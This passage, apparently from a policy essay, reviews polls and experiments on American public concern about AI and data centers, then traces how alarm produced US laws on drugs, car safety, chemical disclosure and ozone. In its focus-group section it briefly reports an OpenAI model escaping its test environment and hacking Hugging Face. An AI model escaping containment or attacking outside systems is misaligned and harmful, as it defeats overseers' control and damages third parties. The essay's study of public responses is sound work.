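Annenberg finished its interviews on July 19, so the survey can't measure the effect of anything that happened in August or September. It does show that before AI's fastest rise on Navigator's list, the data center backlash was growing quickly while general opinion of AI was stable. This makes it harder to credit the rise in priority entirely to warnings about dangerous models.

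People who viewed AI favorably outnumbered those who viewed it unfavorably by 8 points in December 2025, trailed them by 9 points in September 2026, and led by 1 point in October, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). Between September and October, AI became both more popular and a higher priority, which suggests that priority doesn't simply follow dislike. People may like a technology and still want rules for it. In October, for example, 57% of those who said they loved AI wanted more regulation.

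Several possible causes overlapped in those weeks, and national polls can't separate them because all of them reached the same public. In September, many AI leaders called for slower development amid growing warnings about AI's dangers. President Trump held a summit with technology companies and argued that they should regulate themselves. Midterm candidates were campaigning on data centers, which many voters blamed for higher power bills.

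A pollster who interviewed the same people in July and October could see whether those who had heard the warnings changed their answers more than those who hadn't. Even then, people who follow AI news differ from people who don't, and only a randomized experiment removes that problem.

Polls are also poor at predicting what people would do after an event that hasn't happened. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, compares AI to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened. If Jain is right, low salience today is weak evidence that AI would stay unimportant to voters after a disaster.

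### How far data centers stand for AI

News organizations described the exit poll's 56%, the total for "crucial" and "major", in three ways. Nazzaro and Frazin wrote that it was about data centers. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* used the phrase "AI and data centers", and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) used "AI data centers". The differences matter because a voter angry about the water supply and a voter afraid of human extinction could both have called the item crucial.

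If voters understood the item to cover both subjects, at most about 23% considered AI itself crucial, because anyone who did should also have called the combined item crucial. The true share could be much smaller. If voters thought the item meant only the buildings, it is weak evidence of AI's salience.

Many objections to data centers would apply to any large industrial building. The people in Boudreau's September poll worried most that data centers would use too much energy and raise utility bills (44%) and use scarce water (38%). In the Annenberg survey, 60% of people who used AI many times a month opposed local data centers, compared with 64% of people who never used it. If opposition were mainly about AI, the gap should be wider, because the heavy users were much less likely to expect AI to harm the country (29%, compared with 54%).

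Opinions about AI and data centers are still connected. CBS found that voters who thought AI would help society were more open to having a data center in their community. A data center is one of the few parts of the AI industry that voters can see from the road, and a county board can refuse to permit one. People with a vague worry about AI might naturally direct it at a data center.

Support for data centers depends heavily on how a poll describes them. In May 2026, between Annenberg's two polls, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) told people that a data center powers the high-speed internet behind remote work, telehealth and streaming, and did not mention AI. With that description, 49% favored a new one in their community and 40% opposed it. Annenberg asked only about "new data centers in your area" and found 21% in favor in the spring and 14% in the summer.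 Part of the difference is that Annenberg let people choose "neither", and a quarter or more did, but Napolitan's description also seems to have won over many people.

### The parties and the vote

Democrats are usually more critical of AI than Republicans, but the gap depends on the question. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate it.

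In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, from early March 2026, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Republicans were more concerned than average, at 58%, although five weeks earlier Fox had found Democrats more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving too fast. One possible reason is that a question about speed, unlike one about machines taking over, sounds like a question about business and regulation, on which the parties have familiar positions.

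Many people don't side with or trust either party on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in July 2026, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 23% agreed with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats. On climate and the environment, only 24% agreed with neither. Navigator's October poll found Democrats ahead on AI by 32% to 23%, but 44% trusted neither side or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration. AP-NORC found that even among Democrats and Republicans, only about half thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

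In the voting model, someone who gives AI a large weight but thinks both parties are equally bad on it will vote based on other issues. Politicians may see the same figures as an opportunity, since a party that persuaded even half of the undecided 44% would have a clear lead on the issue.

Several Democrats, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, set themselves apart by making opposition to data centers central to their campaigns, and won. CBS reports that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats. But most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted mainly for Republicans. In NBC's version of the exit poll, 76% of all voters were opposed. Most opponents might have voted Democratic even if data centers had not influenced their vote, because opposition was so broad and Democrats won largely on inflation and Trump's unpopularity.

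Voters' own explanations don't settle whether data centers changed their votes. Some people may call the issue crucial because a candidate they already supported kept talking about it. Niemi and Bartels also found that issues people called important did not weigh more heavily in their votes. Wisconsin is another reason for caution, because voters there strongly opposed data centers in a Marquette poll but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. To find out whether the issue changed votes, a researcher would need to know how the same people had planned to vote before the candidates took it up.

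## What experiments show about responses to warnings

Some critics of the AI industry argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim in 2024 on 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them in the United States.

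Participants read five news items, each with a headline and a short opening text. Depending on the group, the items were about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ only in content. Compared with reading nothing, the headlines about catastrophe changed participants' average ratings as follows:

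| What participants rated | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Asterisks mark results that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. Dashes mark questions they didn't ask in that experiment.

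The effects are small. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 people in 100 each moving up one point. But the headlines about catastrophe made people take catastrophe more seriously without clearly reducing their concern about present harms, which they still rated as more likely than catastrophe. Only the drop of 0.42 in May supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. It didn't recur in June. The June figures imply a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely.

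This evidence is about what individuals believe. A regulator with a fixed budget may spend less on one danger because it spends more on another, even if no citizen worries less about either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect on institutions is still an open question.

### Which warnings people prefer

Which warning works best depends on how researchers define "works". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last. Plain statements of a risk to jobs or children did better than appeals to consensus.

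The researchers, who work for organizations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their method can't quite show that, because it measures only which messages people prefer over others. Someone who finds the jobs message very convincing and the extinction message fairly convincing will always pick jobs, so the extinction message will come last even if it changed that person's mind. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also considered catastrophe less likely than present harms, but reading about it changed their ratings.

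Even a popular message may not lead to political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely saw the risk of job loss as political.

### Shorter timelines and closer dangers

Many warnings about AI stress how soon the danger will arrive. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the timing matters in a March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions, with the date given as 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no forecast.

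*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) found that forecasts of disruption from AI, taken together, made people more worried about technological unemployment. But the earlier dates didn't worry people more than the later one, and no forecast changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. The researchers suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

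These null results don't rule out small effects. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 610 people, so the margin of error for comparing two groups on a yes-or-no question is nearly 6 percentage points.

A larger experiment did find a change of about that size on a broader question. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read a statement by a fictitious politician about AI and automation. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs. A balanced version combined the two.

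Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Support for particular policies changed less predictably. All three statements slightly raised support for redistribution, so at least part of the change may have come simply from reading about the subject.

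In both studies, warnings made people uneasy more readily than they made them want a particular law. Battiston and colleagues may have found more demand for government action because their pessimistic statement included a promise as well as a warning, whereas Menon and Zhang's participants read only a forecast. The pessimistic statement increased worry about jobs mostly among people who had been optimistic.

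Setting a date for a danger can make it feel close, and so can writing a personal story about it. *The As-If Machine* (2026), from the University of Michigan, describes an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a future where some risk has come true. In tests on cuts in science funding and satellite cybersecurity, the personal story made the risk feel closer than an ordinary written scenario did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 64% of those who wrote a story felt closer to the risk than the average reader of the scenario.

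Personal stories increased policy support by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellite cybersecurity. They made the two risks feel closer by almost the same amount, so closeness alone can't explain the difference. People may already have had firm opinions about science funding but few about satellites. If so, personal stories may increase support most for policies that hardly anyone has considered.

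### Emails to legislators

Legislators matter more than most citizens in this chain, but they rarely answer surveys, so Schiff and Schiff (2023) studied them by email in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they sent each of more than 7,300 US state legislative offices one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar on AI.

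The researchers counted an office as engaged if anyone in it clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, but the difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, 134 would have responded to a story.

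*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on how state legislators responded to messages about AI. One message told the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others concerned competition between the United States and China. Legislators responded about equally to ethical and economic messages, regardless of party. Offices were more likely to engage if they were in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, or in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

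This evidence is unusually valuable because it shows real behavior by people with power, but clicking takes almost no effort, and the person who clicked may have been an assistant. The emails were sent a year before ChatGPT was released, when few legislators had heard much about AI. Today a legislator may get many such emails a week, so the same story might have less effect.

### A public lecture at Harvard

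*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports larger changes of opinion. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the danger of superhuman AI. After his 13-minute talk, Greg Kestin raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and then the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

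Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This was a move of one range, because the survey offered only seven. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Among the 15 who said they had known little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs.

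These people are unlikely to have heard much else about AI in that hour, so the event probably caused most of the change in their answers. Their beliefs may not have changed as much. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey, and with no control group nobody can measure that pressure. The people who left without answering the second survey may also have been the least impressed. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, which is another reason to want a control group.

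The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. People who choose to attend a talk about this book may be easier to persuade than most, or their views may shift less because so many already agree. The result for newcomers doesn't settle which is true, partly because Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot might have underestimated how much they knew before.

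A better version would need few extra resources. The organizers could let 400 people sign up, choose 200 by lottery to attend that week, and ask the rest to come a week later. If all 400 answered the survey a few days after the first talk, the difference between the groups would show the talk's effect on people who sign up for such talks. To learn about everyone else, researchers would have to recruit people who had not signed up.

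### Demonstrations, incidents and messengers

Seeing what AI can do doesn't necessarily frighten people. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 working-age British participants use generative AI. They felt no more at risk than the other participants and liked the technology better, yet they gave more support to progressive social policy. In an experiment that Battiston and colleagues describe, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models doing the most common core task of the workers' occupations. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

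People's responses probably depend on what they see AI do, and to whom. A chatbot that helps someone write a report looks like a tool, but a video of it doing that person's job may make it look like a replacement. Neither experiment tested a demonstration of something dangerous, such as a model breaking into a computer.

Warnings had a larger effect on managers than on most citizens. In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026, *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*) showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain a two-minute video. Those who saw evidence that AI displaces workers planned to adopt and promote AI less than a control group did, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three scored below the control group's average. The warned managers also planned to hire less. A video about AI's productivity benefits had no significant average effect.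 Managers may have found it easier to see what a warning implied because they were answering about decisions they make themselves. If they act on those intentions, a warning could slow the spread of AI without any change in the law.

An actual incident may be more convincing than a prediction. In July and August 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to conservative and liberal focus groups, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. The July script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In August the firm replaced their warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform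 for sharing AI models. Participants, most of whom had never heard of the incident, then found catastrophic risk much more plausible.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because Engagious didn't assign people to the scripts at random and changed more than the story between them, for example by acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants supported all six proposed regulations even when they didn't worry about catastrophe, so the story may have added little support for those proposals. The sessions do show that an incident can fail as a focusing event because few people hear about it.

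The experiments also don't show whether independent scientists would have been more convincing than the executives. An executive who warns about the company's own product may seem honest, since the warning could hurt sales, or may seem to be boasting about how powerful the product is. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found, in a US panel from 2023 to 2025, that people thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. To compare the messengers fairly, researchers would have to give everyone the same warning and vary only its named source.

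### False alarms

People may ignore a warning if the last one was a false alarm. The best evidence comes from weather warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, when roughly three in four tornado warnings were false alarms. In areas where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed an estimated 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, after adjustment for other differences. The study measured casualties rather than survey answers, but false alarms weren't randomly assigned to areas, so something else about those areas may explain part of the effect.

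In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested in a laboratory how false alarms affect people's responses to warnings. Participants decided, over a series of simulated winter nights, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but failing to salt on a freezing night brought a much larger penalty. Participants saw a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. People who got more false alarms followed the advice less and made worse decisions. The effect was modest, and slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

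The two studies make a good case that false alarms reduce trust when people can quickly check each warning. Warnings about AI catastrophe can't be checked as quickly. Suppose a resident thinks the local forecaster is equally likely to be good, with a tornado following 25% of warnings, or nearly useless, with a tornado following 2.5%. After 20 warnings and no tornado, the odds are about 190 to 1 that the forecaster is nearly useless. Now suppose someone thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% a year or 1%. After five years without a catastrophe, the odds favor the lower figure by only about 1.6 to 1. Someone who treated those years like 20 failed tornado warnings would dismiss the danger much too quickly.

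Another difference is that sheltering from a tornado doesn't stop it, so everyone soon learns whether the warning was right. But if a developer fixes a dangerous model because of a warning, the disaster never happens and the warning may look like a false alarm. Engineers who repaired the world's computers before the year 2000 had this problem.

Warnings with a date are more like weather forecasts because people can check them. Anyone who read in March 2024 that AI would replace workers in many professions by 2026 can now compare that prediction with their own workplace. An early date puts a forecaster's credibility at risk sooner, and in Menon and Zhang's experiment it also did not make people more worried. The weather research suggests that stating the probability is more promising. Someone who hears "one chance in ten" has less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens.

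### From a survey answer to political pressure

The effect of reading a short statement can fade. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between those who had read different statements. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had fallen. These events may have distracted participants from the few paragraphs they had read about AI, but elections can also draw attention away from real warnings.

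Few people act on the attitudes they report. The same researchers offered participants three petitions on Change.org, one optimistic about AI, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did. The link appeared at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures, and the researchers couldn't match signatures to what each participant had read.

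The pessimistic statement increased demand for government action but made no significant difference to people's stated willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced that willingness by 3.0 and 3.5 points, respectively. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but their results support this only for the optimistic and balanced statements.

Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Borwein and colleagues in which AI and automation did less than offshoring to win support for candidates who promised to protect workers. This fits the polls in which most voters worry about AI but few rank it among their top issues. Most of the experiments above measured belief or support for a policy, not how important people considered the issue, so they provide little evidence on whether a warning would make anyone weigh AI more heavily against the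 cost of living.

A survey can also make people pay attention to a warning, which the news can't. Participants in the three-country study couldn't continue until they had correctly answered questions about their statement. If only one adult in five took in the pessimistic statement outside the survey, and it affected them as much as it did participants, national demand for intervention would rise by about 1.3 points, too little for most polls to detect.

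People who follow the news may hear a warning dozens of times in a month, from friends and politicians as well as journalists, along with rebuttals. Many people in the control groups had probably heard warnings about AI before the experiments began, so the experiments measured the effect of one more. Both may help explain why a single message changed so little, while the share of Americans choosing AI in Navigator's polls tripled between December 2025 and October 2026.

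## Cases in which public alarm produced new law

None of those experiments followed people long enough to see a law pass, but historical cases cover that longer period. Four are well documented: the US responses to thalidomide, unsafe cars, the Bhopal gas leak and damage to the ozone layer. In each case, somebody was already working on a proposal when the public became alarmed, and the resulting law often matched that proposal more closely than it did the harm.

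### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the high price of medicines. A former drug company executive complained to the senators about the industry's advertising and said some of the products didn't work. Kefauver's 1961 bill aimed to lower prices and to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more control over how companies tested drugs. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann lists the drug industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some of Kefauver's fellow Democrats among the bill's opponents. The White House didn't support the bill.

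Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, was reviewing thalidomide, a German sedative that some women took for morning sickness. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale if the agency did not act within 60 days. Kelsey thought the company's evidence consisted more of testimonials than of clinical research. She kept sending the application back, even after the company complained to her superior. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked thalidomide to babies born with stunted or missing limbs. Thalidomide caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide.

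Few Americans noticed thalidomide's harm at first. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had seen affected children in Europe, told the FDA about them in April 1962 and later Congress, but newspapers ran only a couple of reports. Kefauver and his staff then leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug to the Washington Post, which published it on July 15. The Post reporter Mintz recalls in *Morton Mintz, NF ’64* that the story made the press and public much more aware of the need to regulate drugs. In August President Kennedy warned that Americans might still have thalidomide in their medicine cabinets. Both houses passed the bill unanimously, according to Time (1962), and Kennedy signed it in October.

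The main facts about thalidomide were the same in July 1962 as in April. The Washington Post's July story added a heroine and a disaster that the United States had narrowly escaped. The story came from Senator Kefauver's staff, who were trying to pass a stalled drug bill. Kingdon described advocates who wait for a problem that suits their proposal, but Kefauver's staff helped create a focusing event from facts that had already been reported.

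The law's main new rule required companies to prove that a drug works before selling it. Thalidomide seemed to work as a sedative, so this rule probably would not have stopped it. Econlib calls the result ironic, because the problem with thalidomide was safety and the existing safety rules had allowed the FDA to catch it. FDA's *The Story Of The Laws Behind The Labels* (1981) defends the new rule by arguing that no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective. That is a good reason to reject a useless drug even if its risks are small, but it doesn't apply to thalidomide, which was useful and had a terrible risk.

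Some of the new law's less famous provisions addressed the harm more directly. The American company had given thalidomide to over 1,000 doctors as part of a supposed clinical investigation, and the doctors gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including more than 600 pregnant women. About 17 American babies had the defects, and Swann attributes about 10 of those cases to the investigation. The law gave the FDA more control over such trials and required patients' informed consent. It also ended the rule that drugs were approved automatically after 60 days, and it made companies report harmful side effects promptly.

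The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes two drug researchers who believe that the FDA could have approved thalidomide even under the 1962 law. Their claim is hard to judge, because Kelsey had already asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, and the company had not supplied it.

Kefauver had originally wanted to increase price competition, but most of the provisions meant to do so had disappeared by the time the bill passed, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy. The public alarm was about deformed babies, so it did little to help him against opponents who wanted to keep prices high.

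### Ralph Nader, General Motors and the car safety law of 1966

Traffic accidents killed about 49,000 Americans in 1965, but a few at a time, and car makers blamed drivers and bad roads. Ford had advertised a car's safety features in 1956. When the car sold poorly, the industry stopped using safety as a selling point, according to *A Moment in Time*, a Federal Highway Administration history (Weingroff, 2021).

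Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut began hearings on road safety in March 1965. That November Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that people would always make mistakes and that manufacturers should build cars that protected them when they did. The book singled out the Corvair, a sporty model from General Motors. It also accused insurers of having known about unsafe designs for years while accepting confidential payments from car makers.

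Nader testified to Ribicoff's subcommittee on February 10, 1966. The next day two men followed him into a Senate office building. They were part of an investigation GM had commissioned through a lawyer, in which detectives questioned Nader's friends and relatives about his private life. GM admitted on March 9 that it had started what it called a routine investigation, and on March 22 its president, James Roche, apologized at a televised hearing. Nader's later lawsuit brought out a secret recording in which the lawyer told a detective that GM wanted "to shut him up".

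The hearings, the book and the scandal may each have moved Congress, but neither the book nor the scandal put car safety on the agenda. Ribicoff's hearings started eight months before the book came out. President Johnson called for action in his State of the Union address in January 1966 and sent Congress a bill on March 2, a week before GM's admission.

The scandal probably made the law stronger. Johnson's bill would have allowed but not required the government to set safety standards. Ribicoff wanted mandatory standards, which the industry opposed. The Senate Commerce Committee adopted them anyway, and the full Senate passed the bill 76 to 0 on June 24, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. The House passed its own version in August with no votes against, and Johnson signed the bill on September 9. *Automotive News* wrote that the law was much stronger than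 anyone could have imagined 15 months earlier.

When Jerome Sonosky, the subcommittee's chief counsel, heard that men had followed Nader, he predicted that a law would result, telling Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed."

The book's contribution is harder to isolate. It had sold steadily, but became a huge bestseller only after the scandal. Without the book, though, GM would have had less reason to investigate Nader, and viewers might not have known what he was accusing the company of. Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) reports that Robert Lutz, a former GM executive, said 50 years later that the book had a "seminal effect". The hearings also deserve more credit than they usually get, because Ribicoff's subcommittee had questioned 46 witnesses and produced 1,600 pages of testimony by the end of March 1966, so Congress had plenty of material when voters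 started paying attention.

This Congress might have passed a strong law anyway, since it was already passing many consumer protection laws as part of Johnson's Great Society program. That may explain why the bill passed, but not why Johnson's own version was so much weaker than the one he signed.

Carmakers had avoided mentioning safety in their advertisements. Besides setting standards, the law required them to notify buyers, dealers and the government of safety defects.

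### Bhopal and the right to know

In early December 1984, 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know* (Wolf, 1996) puts the toll at more than 2,500 deaths and over 200,000 injuries. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Lessons of Bhopal*, Amnesty International later estimated that another 15,000 people died of the effects in the following years.

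In August 1985, another toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and sent at least 135 people to the hospital, according to Mike Tony of the *Charleston Gazette-Mail*. The leak was far less harmful than Bhopal, but in Slovic's terms it carried a large signal. It happened in the United States, at a plant that belonged to the same company, which made it harder for Americans to think of Bhopal as a foreign disaster.

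Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. President Reagan signed it on October 17, 1986, as part of a larger law renewing Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up hazardous waste. The Congressional Research Service (2009) writes that Bhopal motivated many members of Congress to support legislation to reduce the risk of chemical accidents.

Half of the act deals with accidents. It requires states and communities to plan for chemical emergencies, and it requires companies to tell local officials which hazardous chemicals they store, so a fire chief can know what is in the tanks before an emergency.

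The act's best-known creation, the Toxics Release Inventory, has much less to do with Bhopal. It is a public database of the toxic chemicals that factories release each year, mostly during normal operation. An annual total would not have warned anyone in Bhopal or Institute about a sudden leak. The inventory came from a different campaign, by workers and residents who wanted to know about their long-term exposure to chemicals. Several states had already passed laws to give them this information, including New Jersey, whose 1983 law covered both workers and communities.

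Without Bhopal, these campaigners might have kept winning one state at a time. The disaster gave them national attention, and the renewal of Superfund gave them a bill that Congress was likely to pass in some form. It is impossible to say which mattered more.

The 1986 act mostly provided for planning and disclosure, but Montgomery (1986) argued in *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents* that an effective program had to prevent accidents as well as plan for them. Congress did not impose broad duties to prevent chemical accidents until it amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. Disclosure came first because campaigners had a disclosure law ready when the public was alarmed.

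### The ozone layer: a law before the harm

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and break down, releasing chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom could destroy many ozone molecules.

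At a press conference, Molina and Rowland said that a 10% loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. They called for a boycott and a ban on CFC sprays. At the time of their warning, nobody had observed any loss of ozone from CFCs.

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told senators that the theory was purely speculative but promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

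The industry soon split. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced at a well-attended press conference that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and New York required labels on cans that contained CFCs. Annual CFC emissions from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's 1978 press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15*. This 41% drop came before any federal ban.

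In 1977 Congress allowed the EPA to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to endanger health by damaging the ozone layer, even without proof of harm. In March 1978 federal agencies ordered an end to most CFC sprays, with exemptions for products such as some inhaled medicines. Sweden and Canada were also acting, but most European governments did little.

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, gives two reasons why the warning about CFCs in spray cans succeeded without a disaster: people could easily picture skin cancer, and giving up the cans cost them little. The warning was enough to remove CFCs only where replacing them was cheap. Refrigerators contained the same chemicals, and the scientific evidence was the same, but when the EPA proposed extending the limits beyond aerosols in 1980, nothing came of it for years. Replacing the CFCs in refrigerators would have been expensive,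 and public interest had declined once the sprays were gone. The Reagan administration was unsympathetic, and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%.

### The ozone hole and DuPont's change of position

In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring and that the total amount had dropped by 40% since 1957.

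Japanese scientists had published similar measurements the year before, and almost nobody noticed. Andersen and colleagues say the Japanese team did not recognize the significance of its findings or bring them to policymakers. Joseph Farman, one of the British scientists, organized news conferences and confidently blamed CFCs, although his team had not proved the cause. The name "ozone hole" and NASA's images of it then spread the alarm. As with thalidomide, the facts had been available for some time before someone presented them as a frightening story and the alarm began.

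In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. The company still denied any immediate danger, but said that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth. It added that, with the right incentives, substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years.

DuPont's executives said they were following the science, and some evidence supports this. In June 1986, two of the company's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested.

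*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that profit was more important. CFCs were no longer very profitable, while DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that price while they could buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. Company officials also expected strict American rules if they did nothing, and preferred an international agreement that would bind their European competitors too.

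DuPont's earlier behavior fits this account well. It had stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. The company's new calculations may have persuaded its scientists, but the threat of regulation gave its managers a reason to act on them. Smith (1998) adds that DuPont gave different audiences different explanations for its actions, so its stated motives are weak evidence.

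Whatever the motive, the statement affected the negotiations. Opponents of regulation had long argued that society couldn't manage without CFCs, and this argument became much weaker once the industry conceded that it could supply substitutes within five years. Disclosure usually follows a law, but in this case a voluntary disclosure helped to produce one.

American officials also had their own reasons to support a treaty. The Senate voted 80 to 2 in 1987 to ask President Reagan for strong action. The EPA and the president's economic advisers both estimated that ozone loss would cause more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165. According to Sunstein, the United States would have gained from restricting CFCs even if no other country did. This explains why the American government wanted a treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe help to explain why the largest producer did not try to stop one.

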